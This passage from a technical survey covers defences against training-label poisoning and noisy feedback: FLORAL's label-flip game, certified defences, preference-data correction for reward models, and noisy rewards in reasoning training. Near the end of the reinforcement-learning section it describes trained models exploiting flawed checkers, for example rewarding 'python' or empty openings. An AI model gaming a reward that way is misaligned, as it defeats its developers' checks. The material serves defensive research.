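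This is a reasonable shortcut, but it doesn't prove that support vectors are the worst targets, because the dual variables describe influence before the flip. After the flip, the distant point has a margin of −3 and would become a support vector with the maximum $\lambda_i$, unless the boundary moved a long way.

Bal and colleagues' own experiments suggest that distant flips can be very harmful. One of their datasets, Moon, has two curved classes of artificial points in the plane. They poisoned it by flipping the labels of the points farthest from a straight line fitted between the classes. With 25% of the labels flipped, an ordinary SVM's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 71.7%. Three published attacks that search for damaging flips, alfa-tilt, alfa and LFA, lowered it to 72.2%, 75.0% and 82.2%. One distant flip looks like an outlier, but the SVM probably fits 125 of them side by side as a region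 of the other class. The objection is strongest when the opponent can flip only a few labels.

### FLORAL's game

Bal and colleagues' method, FLORAL, trains a kernel SVM against a simulated opponent. Each round has the same steps.

1. The opponent ranks the training examples by dual variable and takes the top $B$ as candidates.
2. It flips the labels of $k$ candidates, chosen at random. In the experiments $B$ was $2k$.
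3. The model takes one gradient step on the SVM's dual problem with the flipped labels $\tilde y$:

$$z=\lambda-\eta\,(\tilde Q\lambda-\mathbf 1),\qquad \tilde Q_{ij}=\tilde y_i\,\tilde y_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$$

4. It projects $z$ onto the nearest values that satisfy the SVM's constraints, $0\le\lambda_i\le C$ and $\sum_i\tilde y_i\lambda_i=0$.

Each round of flips starts from the labels in the dataset, so flips don't accumulate across rounds. The model minimises the SVM's objective, while the opponent maximises the sum of the dual variables of the points it flips. This is a non-zero-sum Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the model) moves and a follower (the opponent) responds.

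For example, let four points have labels $(+,+,-,-)$ and dual variables $(0.6,\,0.2,\,0.5,\,0.3)$, with $C=1$. Suppose the points are so far apart that the kernel is 1 between a point and itself and almost 0 otherwise. With $B=2$, the candidates are the first and third points. Suppose the first is drawn and its label is flipped. A gradient step with $\eta=0.1$ gives $(0.64,\,0.28,\,0.55,\,0.37)$. The second point is now the only positive one, so its dual variable must equal the sum of the other three. The nearest values that satisfy this are $(0.32,\,0.60,\,0.23,\,0.05)$. The flipped point has lost almost half its influence, and the second point's has tripled. Over many rounds, the boundary depends less on any particular label.

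FLORAL can also undo flips that were in the data from the start. If a false label strongly influences the boundary, the simulated opponent is likely to flip it, which makes it correct. On Moon, this reversed 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels on average.

### What the stability theorem covers

An equilibrium of the game is a set of dual variables $\hat\lambda$, together with the flips the opponent would choose in response, at which the training step changes nothing. Bal and colleagues prove that such a point is locally stable if the step size is small enough. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that

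$$\lVert\lambda_0-\hat\lambda\rVert_\infty<\delta\;\Rightarrow\;\lVert\lambda_t-\hat\lambda\rVert_\infty<\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } t>0,\ \text{ and }\lambda_t\to\hat\lambda$$

Training that starts close enough to an equilibrium stays close and converges to it. The proof uses the fact that, near the equilibrium, the $k$ largest dual variables belong to the same examples as at the equilibrium. The opponent therefore keeps flipping the same labels, and training reduces to ordinary SVM training, in which every step brings $\lambda$ closer to the equilibrium.

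This requires the opponent to flip the top $k$ every time, but the algorithm in the experiments draws $k$ at random from a larger group, so its flips keep changing. The proof also assumes that the dual variables have no ties. In a soft-margin SVM, every point with a margin below 1 has a dual variable of exactly $C$, so when more than $k$ points violate the margin, as is likely with noisy data, they tie for the largest value.

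In practice, training starts from $\lambda=0$, which may be far from any equilibrium. A separate result holds for every starting point, but only if the effect of $k$ flips on the solution is small compared with the gap between the $k$-th and the next largest dual variable. That gap is zero when the two variables are tied. Neither result guarantees a minimum accuracy under attack, so the evidence for FLORAL's accuracy under attack is only experimental.

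### Results by share of flipped labels

In the experiments, every method was trained on the poisoned labels and tested on correct ones. The table shows accuracy on Moon at the end of training, averaged over five runs. Curie is an older defence that clusters the data and discards suspicious points.

| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Curie | Neural network | Network with adversarial training on inputs |
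|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 94.1% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| 5% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 90.3% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| 15% | 91.7% | 82.3% | 85.8% | 82.6% | 87.1% |
| 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.7% | 85.3% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 69.7% | 64.7% | 65.5% |

FLORAL loses almost no accuracy on clean labels, and its largest gains over the ordinary SVM come when 15% or 20% of labels are flipped. Training against changed inputs, the method described earlier for images, helped the neural network at those two levels but made little difference at 10% and 25%. Bal and colleagues also report the highest accuracy each method reached during training, which is usually more favourable. A defender could not use that peak to decide when to stop training, because finding it requires correct labels.

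The largest test used IMDB film reviews and the language model RoBERTa. Bal and colleagues flipped the labels of the reviews that most influenced a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on clean data. They then compared RoBERTa fine-tuned on the poisoned labels with SVMs whose inputs were RoBERTa's embeddings, which summarize each review in 768 numbers.

| Labels flipped | FLORAL on embeddings | Ordinary SVM on embeddings | RoBERTa tuned on the poisoned labels |
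|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| 30% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 83.6% |
| 35% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 80.5% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% |

At 40%, FLORAL beats RoBERTa by 9.2 percentage points, but an ordinary SVM on the same embeddings beats it by 8.7, so the simulated opponent adds about half a point. Bal and colleagues' description suggests that the RoBERTa that produced the embeddings was trained on clean labels. If so, the SVMs benefited indirectly from labels that a real victim of poisoning would not have, which makes the comparison with RoBERTa unfair.

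The evidence for the game itself is better on small datasets. In telling handwritten ones from sevens, with 25% of the labels flipped by FLORAL's own attack rule, FLORAL kept 83.0% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for an ordinary SVM and 82.2% for Curie. On Moon, it also beat the ordinary SVM by a wide margin under the alfa-tilt and LFA attacks, but by only 1.3 points under alfa with 25% of the labels flipped. A method that relabels points whose labels disagree with their neighbours' beat FLORAL under alfa at 10%, 95.4% to 90.2%, but had the lowest accuracy on clean Moon labels, 88.1%.

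FLORAL's accuracy depends strongly on the number of simulated flips. More flips improve accuracy on heavily poisoned data and reduce it on clean data. Bal and colleagues report the number that worked best in each case, and they gave several rival methods the true share of flipped labels. A defender would not know the best number of flips or the true share of flipped labels. For more than two classes, FLORAL trains one SVM per class, with an opponent for each. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that its protection may vary against other attacks.

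### Certified defences

A certificate for label flips proves that a given prediction would stay the same if an opponent flipped any set of up to $r$ training labels. So if the opponent has already flipped up to $r$ labels, a model trained on the correct ones would have made the same prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, since a model trained on correct labels can also make mistakes.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends randomised smoothing from images to training labels by treating both as cases of one general guarantee. Conceptually, many classifiers vote on the test example, each trained on a copy of the training data in which every label has been flipped at random with probability $q$.

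Let $q=0.1$, and suppose 4% of the classifiers disagree with the majority. In the worst case, all of them were trained on copies of the data in which one particular label was randomly flipped. If the opponent flips that label in the original data, the share of copies with the flipped value rises from 10% to 90%. The disagreement can therefore grow ninefold, to 36%, which is still a minority. One flip cannot change the prediction if fewer than 5.6% of the classifiers disagree, and for two flips the limit is 0.6%.

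More random flipping makes the certificate easier to obtain. At $q=0.4$, one flipped label cannot change the majority vote as long as no more than a third of the classifiers disagree with it. But more flipping also corrupts more of the training labels. Bal and colleagues tested the method on ones and sevens with clean labels, and its accuracy was 97.3% at $q=0.1$ and 83.6% at $q=0.4$. With 10% of the labels poisoned, its best accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 97.8% for FLORAL. Part of that gap arises because the smoothed classifier is linear, whereas FLORAL can learn a curved boundary. Smoothing also provides a guarantee against attacks nobody has tried, which FLORAL lacks and this comparison does not measure.

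*Partition aggregation* splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and predicts by majority vote. A flipped label lies in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 70 of 100 classifiers vote for one of two classes, the opponent must change 20 votes to force a tie, so the prediction is safe against 19 flips. The drawback is that each classifier is trained on only a hundredth of the data.

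Both methods make worst-case assumptions about the classifiers. The proof for partition aggregation assumes that a single flip can change any classifier's vote, although many classifiers would need several. If each of those 70 classifiers needed at least three flips, the prediction would be safe against 59 flips. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, address this with ScaLabelCert, which calculates in polynomial time exactly how many flips a neural network can withstand. On CIFAR-10, the median number of flips they certified over the test images was up to 26.5% higher than with the existing approach, and they used a hundredth as many parts. Splitting the data into many parts may therefore be less necessary than researchers had thought.

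An exact certificate requires finding the label flips that do the most harm after retraining, a problem that FLORAL's ranking avoids. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) solves it using the equivalence between a sufficiently wide neural network and an SVM with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. The opponent's problem contains the SVM's training problem, which can be replaced by the conditions that the dual variables satisfy at the optimum. Further rewriting gives a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. None of these steps involves an approximation, so the answer is exact for the SVM. For a real network, exactness depends on the network being wide enough.

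Such programs can take very long to solve when there are many labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that an earlier certificate for graph neural networks scaled only to 100 to 200 training labels. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The paper's own label certificate scales to large graphs, including ogbn-arxiv, a standard benchmark of linked papers. The paper also covers an opponent who tampers with the links, and describes its guarantees as the first effective ones for graph neural networks against both kinds of poisoning.

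## Unreliable feedback: preference data and rewards for language models

Language models also learn from labels. After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers fine-tune it on example answers, train it on people's choices between two answers, or let it attempt problems whose solutions a program can check. The example answers, the choices and the program's checks can all be wrong.

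### Wrong example answers

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares wrong answers with errors in the input text. The wrong answers were reversed sentiment labels on reviews, or answers and translations taken from unrelated examples. The input errors were misspellings in about 10% of words, or grammatical mistakes such as "is" for "are" in about 15%. The table gives scores at a noise level of 40%, using accuracy for sentiment and overlap with a reference answer for the other two tasks.

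| Task | Model | Clean data | Wrong answers | Misspellings | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Qwen2, 0.5 billion weights | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Question answering | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Question answering | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| English to French | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
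| English to French | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong answers did far more harm than misspelled inputs, but the comparison is uneven because a misspelled review is still readable, while a reversed label is completely wrong. Individual scores are also erratic. For example, Llama-2 scored 52.2 in question answering with 30% wrong answers, well below its score with 40%. Wrong answers harmed translation least, perhaps because unrelated French sentences have no common pattern to learn, whereas every wrong sentiment label points to the same wrong class.

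### Learning from choices between two answers

Many requests, such as one for advice on a gift, have no single correct answer. Developers therefore show people two answers and ask which is better. A reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that explains these choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The training loss is $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_l$ the score of the rejected one. If answer A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 88%. The loss is 0.127 if they choose A and 2.127 if they choose B. This is the logistic loss again, with the difference in scores as the margin.

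Now suppose 20% of choices are recorded the wrong way round. A then appears to win $0.8\cdot0.881+0.2\cdot0.119=72.8\%$ of the time, so an uncorrected model learns a difference of 0.99 instead of 2. The learned difference cannot exceed $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$, however much better one answer is.

The learned scores still rank the answers correctly, but the size of the difference in score matters in the next stage, when the language model is trained to produce high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With a penalty weight of 1, ideal training multiplies the model's odds of producing A rather than B by $e^{2}=7.4$ if it uses the true difference, but by only 2.7 if it uses the learned one.

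Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for a known flip rate $\varepsilon$. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model's own probabilities and needs no separate reward model. Write $\ell(w,l)$ for the usual loss and $\ell(l,w)$ for the loss if the choice had gone the other way. The corrected loss is

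$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l)-\varepsilon\,\ell(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In the example, the corrected loss is −0.540 when the recorded choice is A and 2.794 when it is B. If the person chose A, the average is $0.8\cdot(-0.540)+0.2\cdot2.794=0.127$, which is the uncorrected loss for the correct record. This is backward correction with a symmetric transition matrix.

An older method, conservative DPO, adds the two losses with weights $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ instead of subtracting one from the other. Like label smoothing, it adds to the noise in the targets, which shrinks the learned difference further, from 0.99 to 0.56. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments on generated film reviews and on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations, the corrected loss did better than ordinary and conservative DPO.

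Even with correction, flipped labels increase the amount of data needed to guarantee a given error. For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. Compared with training on unflipped labels, keeping that limit the same takes 2.8 times as much data at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as much at 40%.

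### How often people disagree

Nobody observes the flip rate directly, but datasets with several annotators per pair show how often people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two such datasets in *Diverging Preferences*, leaving out pairs that annotators rated only as ties or slight preferences. Annotators chose different answers for 39% of the remaining pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

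Estimates of the share of wrong labels vary much more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39.0% for HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP. Taken literally, the SHP figure means that the labels are almost random, and the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ would be about 22. But the estimate may also count differences of opinion as errors.

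A single noise rate describes preference data poorly because noise varies between comparisons. If someone asks to move a meeting to 10 am and one answer proposes 2 pm, few annotators will choose that answer by accident. If someone is upset and one answer gives practical advice while the other gives sympathy, annotators will disagree.

### CleanRM: a separate error rate for each rating

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate error rates for every example with the help of a few trusted labels. Their method uses single ratings of 0 or 1, such as likes, because users rarely compare two answers in ordinary use. For each question and answer $x$, a small network estimates $\mu(x)$, the chance that a good answer is recorded as bad, and $\nu(x)$, the chance of the opposite error. The recorded rating $r$ then becomes

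$$\hat r=\frac{r-\nu(x)}{1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)}$$

With $\mu=0.1$ and $\nu=0.2$, a recorded 1 becomes 1.14 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.29. For an answer that is actually good, these values average to $0.9\cdot1.14+0.1\cdot(-0.29)=1$.

To estimate the error rates, CleanRM compares the adjusted ratings with the trusted ones by optimal transport, which calculates the smallest total distance for turning one collection of points into another. The distance between two examples depends on how much their ratings and their texts differ. Comparing ratings alone could make the overall share of good ratings correct while matching unrelated answers. The network adjusts its error rates to reduce the total distance, and the reward model then trains with backward correction, using the estimated rates for each example.

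Pan and colleagues converted the scores in three public datasets to 0 or 1. They kept 5% of the training ratings clean and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that varied between examples. They compared CleanRM with uncorrected training and 20 other ways of handling noise. The table shows $R^2$ on clean test ratings. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 is the score for always predicting the average.

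| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| SelectiveRM, best without clean ratings | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, best rival with clean ratings | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

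When CleanRM uses one error rate for all examples, it loses 46% of its gain over uncorrected training on HelpSteer, 60% on UltraFeedback and 75% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Replacing backward with forward correction lowers $R^2$ on HelpSteer to 0.232, although forward correction usually did better in Patrini and colleagues' image experiments. CleanRM has the lowest mean squared error on all three datasets, but several other methods have a lower mean absolute error. Mean absolute error favours predictions close to 0 or 1, so it is less suitable for judging probabilities.

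Better reward models also produced safer language models. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reward models learned from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The model's safety score was 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM.

The artificial errors fit CleanRM's assumptions because a network can learn how their rates depend on the example. Real errors might also depend on who gave the rating. The main comparison lacks a reward model trained only on the clean 5%. On Clothing1M, a model trained only on a small clean set beat a corrected model trained on a much larger set of noisy labels, so the clean ratings alone might provide some of CleanRM's gain.

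### Disagreement that is not error

CleanRM assumes that every answer has a true rating. In the example of the upset user, Pan and colleagues suppose that the practical answer is truly better, so they treat preferences for the sympathetic answer as noise. But people who prefer sympathy may value different qualities in an answer.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find out why annotators disagreed. Disagreement over a single pair could have several causes.

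| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Mistakes or nonsense in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Even the last row is not a count of annotators' mistakes, because people can notice the same error in an answer and disagree about how serious it is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences.

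Correcting for such disagreement as if it were label noise exaggerates the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, and nobody makes a mistake. A model trained on every vote with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss learns a probability of 0.6 that the short answer is preferred. With a loss corrected for an assumed flip rate of 30%, it learns $(0.6-0.3)/(1-0.6)=0.75$. At 40%, it learns that everyone prefers the short answer. Many developers take a majority vote before training, which has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even when trained on all the votes.

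If 60% of votes favor the short answer and 40% don't, people may differ in taste, or everyone may prefer the short answer and 40% of the choices were recorded wrongly. We can't tell which from the votes alone. Asking the same people again would help, because they should repeat a choice more reliably if it reflects a stable preference than if it was a careless click.

Some reward models preserve information about disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues' model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, and it was better at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also trains a reward model to predict a mean and a spread, using the share of annotators who chose each answer. Developers still have to decide whether the language model should follow the majority, adapt to each user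 or ask what the user wants.

The objection is strong for length, style and many refusals, where a correction would remove the views of a minority, but weak for errors like the meeting at the wrong time. CleanRM could help with errors like that, but whoever supplies the trusted 5% also decides which preferences count as true. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that labels from a language model guided by human annotations matched verified human labels 87% of the time on uncontroversial pairs and 77% on potentially controversial ones.

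### How wrong answers enter reasoning training

Mathematics avoids most of this problem because an answer is usually right or wrong. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives a reward of 1 to attempts that match the answer key and 0 to the others. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt $k$ with the rest of its group:

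$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage $A_k$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts match the key, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that a wrong answer key actively harms training only if the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer. Suppose the key says 17 and the correct answer is 12. If no attempt gives 17, every reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. They call such a label inactive. If two attempts give 17, training reinforces them and makes 12 less likely, so the label is active.

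Their remedy, Online Label Refinement (OLR), uses the fact that accuracy on mislabelled problems also rises early in training, because skills learned from correctly labelled problems carry over. After a few passes through the data, OLR replaces a problem's answer key with the model's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent over time and has been the most common one more often than any other so far.

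Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights, on 800 problems. For active noise, they replaced the answer in the key with a wrong answer that the model had just given. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests. The model averaged 24.8 on these tests before training.

| Wrong keys | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with OLR | Active, GRPO | Active, with OLR |
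|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

OLR helped in every row, though by uneven amounts. At 50% noise, more than 90% of the replacement keys were correct. TTRL, which trains on the model's majority answers without any key, scored 36.9, slightly more than GRPO with half the keys wrong. Selecting examples with a small loss, which works well for images, reduced the score under active noise from 35.5 to 18.1. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all attempts received the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

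OLR depends on the model's majority answer being right. If a model becomes steadily more confident in a wrong answer, OLR can overwrite a correct key. Its theory assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong key, an assumption that is least plausible for the hardest problems.

### Why some studies find that wrong rewards hardly matter

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and the model Qwen-2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance in programming. Reversing all the test results for 20% of groups lowered the average score by less than one percentage point, and reversing them for 30% lowered it by about two, though the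 uncertainty was larger than one point.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that at least 16% of a set of supposedly wrong answers from earlier work were correct. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the wrong answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with correct answers, and similar to its accuracy when any answer in the right format was rewarded. They also corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Training with the original human errors reduced accuracy by 5% to 12% across five models.

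The two papers' measurements conflict less than their titles do. Zhu and Kang's model lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 when trained with half the answers wrong, and Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points with 40% of rewards reversed. The models and training methods differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but part of the disagreement is over whether a loss of this size is small.

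The type of error also matters. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage, so if this happens at random with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one. At $p = 0.4$, it is a fifth of its correct size but still has the correct sign. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) generalises this to checkers that wrongly accept and wrongly reject answers at different rates. The model improves if the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, and gets worse if it is less likely to. Errors from a fixed wrong answer key do not average out, because the key rewards the same wrong answer each time.

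Random errors can also be more harmful when they affect attempts separately than when they reverse the rewards of a whole group. If all eight attempts in a group are correct, reversing every reward leaves all the advantages at 0, but reversing only one gives that correct attempt an advantage of −2.65. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a 10% error rate reduced the best score from 0.900 to 0.891 when errors affected whole groups and to 0.864 when they affected attempts separately, though the 0.864 figure comes from only two runs. Lv and colleagues assumed that separate errors would have little effect.

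Tolerance of wrong rewards also depends on the model's existing abilities. Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking any answers, and Qwen still reached a peak of 70.2%, so much of the improvement seems to come from abilities it already had. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker reasoner, collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. Some Qwen models may also have been trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on newly generated calculations only when the rewards were correct.

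The most dangerous reward errors are those the model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, a language model acting as the checker approved openings with no content, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns a reward, so it can find a checker's weak points much as an attacker would. A checker's average error rate, measured before training, does not reveal this risk. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against such errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

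## Uncertain weights: training against the worst nearby model

In this section, model uncertainty means that the network in use has weights $w+v$ instead of $w$. Training can prepare for this by searching for the most harmful $v$ at each step, though most researchers who do so mainly want better accuracy on new data.

### Flat and sharp minima

For fixed training data, every setting of the weights has a loss. With two weights, the loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape, with the weights as coordinates. Training moves downhill to a low point, or minimum. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low for some distance around it and sharp if the loss rises steeply.

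The simplest landscape has a single weight and the loss

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\,a\,w^2$$

which is zero at $w=0$. If the weight can change by up to 0.1, the worst loss is $\tfrac12\cdot a\cdot 0.1^2=0.005a$. That is 0.5 when $a=100$ and 0.005 when $a=1$. Ordinary training has no reason to prefer either valley, because both have zero loss at the bottom.

The number $a$ is the curvature. In a real network, the curvature depends on the direction of the weight change, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. Near a minimum, the worst weight change of length $\rho$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda\rho^2$.

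Flat minima might generalise better because new data have a slightly different loss landscape from the training data. If the lowest point for new data is at $w=0.1$ instead of $w=0$, a model trained to $w=0$ has a loss of 0.5 in the sharp valley and 0.005 in the flat one. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces another argument to the 1990s. Weights at a flat minimum need fewer digits, so the model takes less information to describe and should overfit less.

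### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned this idea into a practical method, SAM. They start from a theorem that limits the loss on new data. With high probability, it is at most the worst training loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. SAM therefore minimises that worst training loss, usually with an added penalty on large weights:

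$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert v\rVert_2\le\rho}\;L(w+v)$$

An exact search for the worst $v$ would take too long, so SAM uses a first-order approximation. For a small change,

$$L(w+v)\approx L(w)+v\cdot\nabla L(w)$$

Among all changes of length $\rho$, the one that points along the gradient makes this largest:

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert_2}$$

SAM then calculates the gradient at the altered weights but applies it to the original ones:

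$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat v)$$

The true gradient of the worst-case loss has an extra term, because $\hat v$ depends on $w$. Foret and colleagues omit this term to save time. Including it also made the results worse in an early experiment. Each step still needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step.

The two valleys show why SAM avoids sharp minima. Let $\rho=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, and start at $w=0.01$. In the sharp valley, an ordinary step lands exactly at the bottom. SAM instead uses the gradient at 0.11, which is 11, and moves to $-0.1$. It then alternates between 0.1 and $-0.1$, so the loss stays at 0.5. In the flat valley, the gradient at 0.11 is only 0.11, so SAM moves to 0.0089. In a landscape with many valleys, the large steps can carry SAM out of a sharp one.

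Foret and colleagues found that SAM led to lower curvature, as expected. For one network on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. SAM also lowered the error of a standard network on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 16.5%, even though Foret and colleagues let the ordinary runs train for twice as long.

On ImageNet, the gain from SAM depended on the network and the amount of training. A 152-layer network had an error of 19.2% after 100 passes through the data with SAM, compared with 20.3% after 200 ordinary passes, which take about as much computation. With the same numbers of passes, a 50-layer network had a slightly higher error with SAM, 22.5% compared with 22.3%. Doubling the passes for both methods lowered its error with SAM to 21.4%, while its error with ordinary training stayed at 22.3%.

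The theorem concerns a single weight change for the whole training set, but SAM works better with a separate change for each small group of examples. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) report in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* that a single change for each batch brings no gain over ordinary training unless the batches are small. The most effective version calculates a separate change for every example. Part of SAM's success may therefore come from something other than the flatness in the theorem.

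### Why SAM resists wrong labels

SAM also helps when some training labels are wrong, although it was not designed for label noise. Foret and colleagues replaced a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and tested on correctly labeled images. *SAMPa* (2024), which introduces a version of SAM that computes its two gradients in parallel, repeats this experiment with the same type of network.

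| Wrong labels | Ordinary (Foret and colleagues) | SAM (Foret and colleagues) | Ordinary (*SAMPa*) | SAM (*SAMPa*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 95.1% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 89.8% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 90.5% | 76.3% | 83.8% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 77.9% | 44.4% | 48.0% |

In 2020, SAM came close to MentorMix, a more complex method built for noisy labels, which scored 94.2% at 40% noise. *SAMPa* reports much smaller gains from SAM. At 40% noise, the two papers' results for ordinary training differ by 15 points, so their training procedures must differ in ways that affect the results. SAM helps in both papers, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

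Flatness at the end of training cannot be the whole explanation. Baek and colleagues point out that test accuracy with noisy labels peaks partway through training, long before the weights reach a minimum. Their account starts from the fact that networks learn correct labels first. For two classes, the gradient for one example has two factors:

$$-\nabla_w\,\ell = y\;\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_w f_w(x)$$

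Here $m$ is the margin, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the model gives to the class opposite the label, and $\nabla_w f_w(x)$ measures how the output changes with each weight. As the model learns the correctly labeled examples, $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks for them, and the mislabeled examples begin to dominate the updates.

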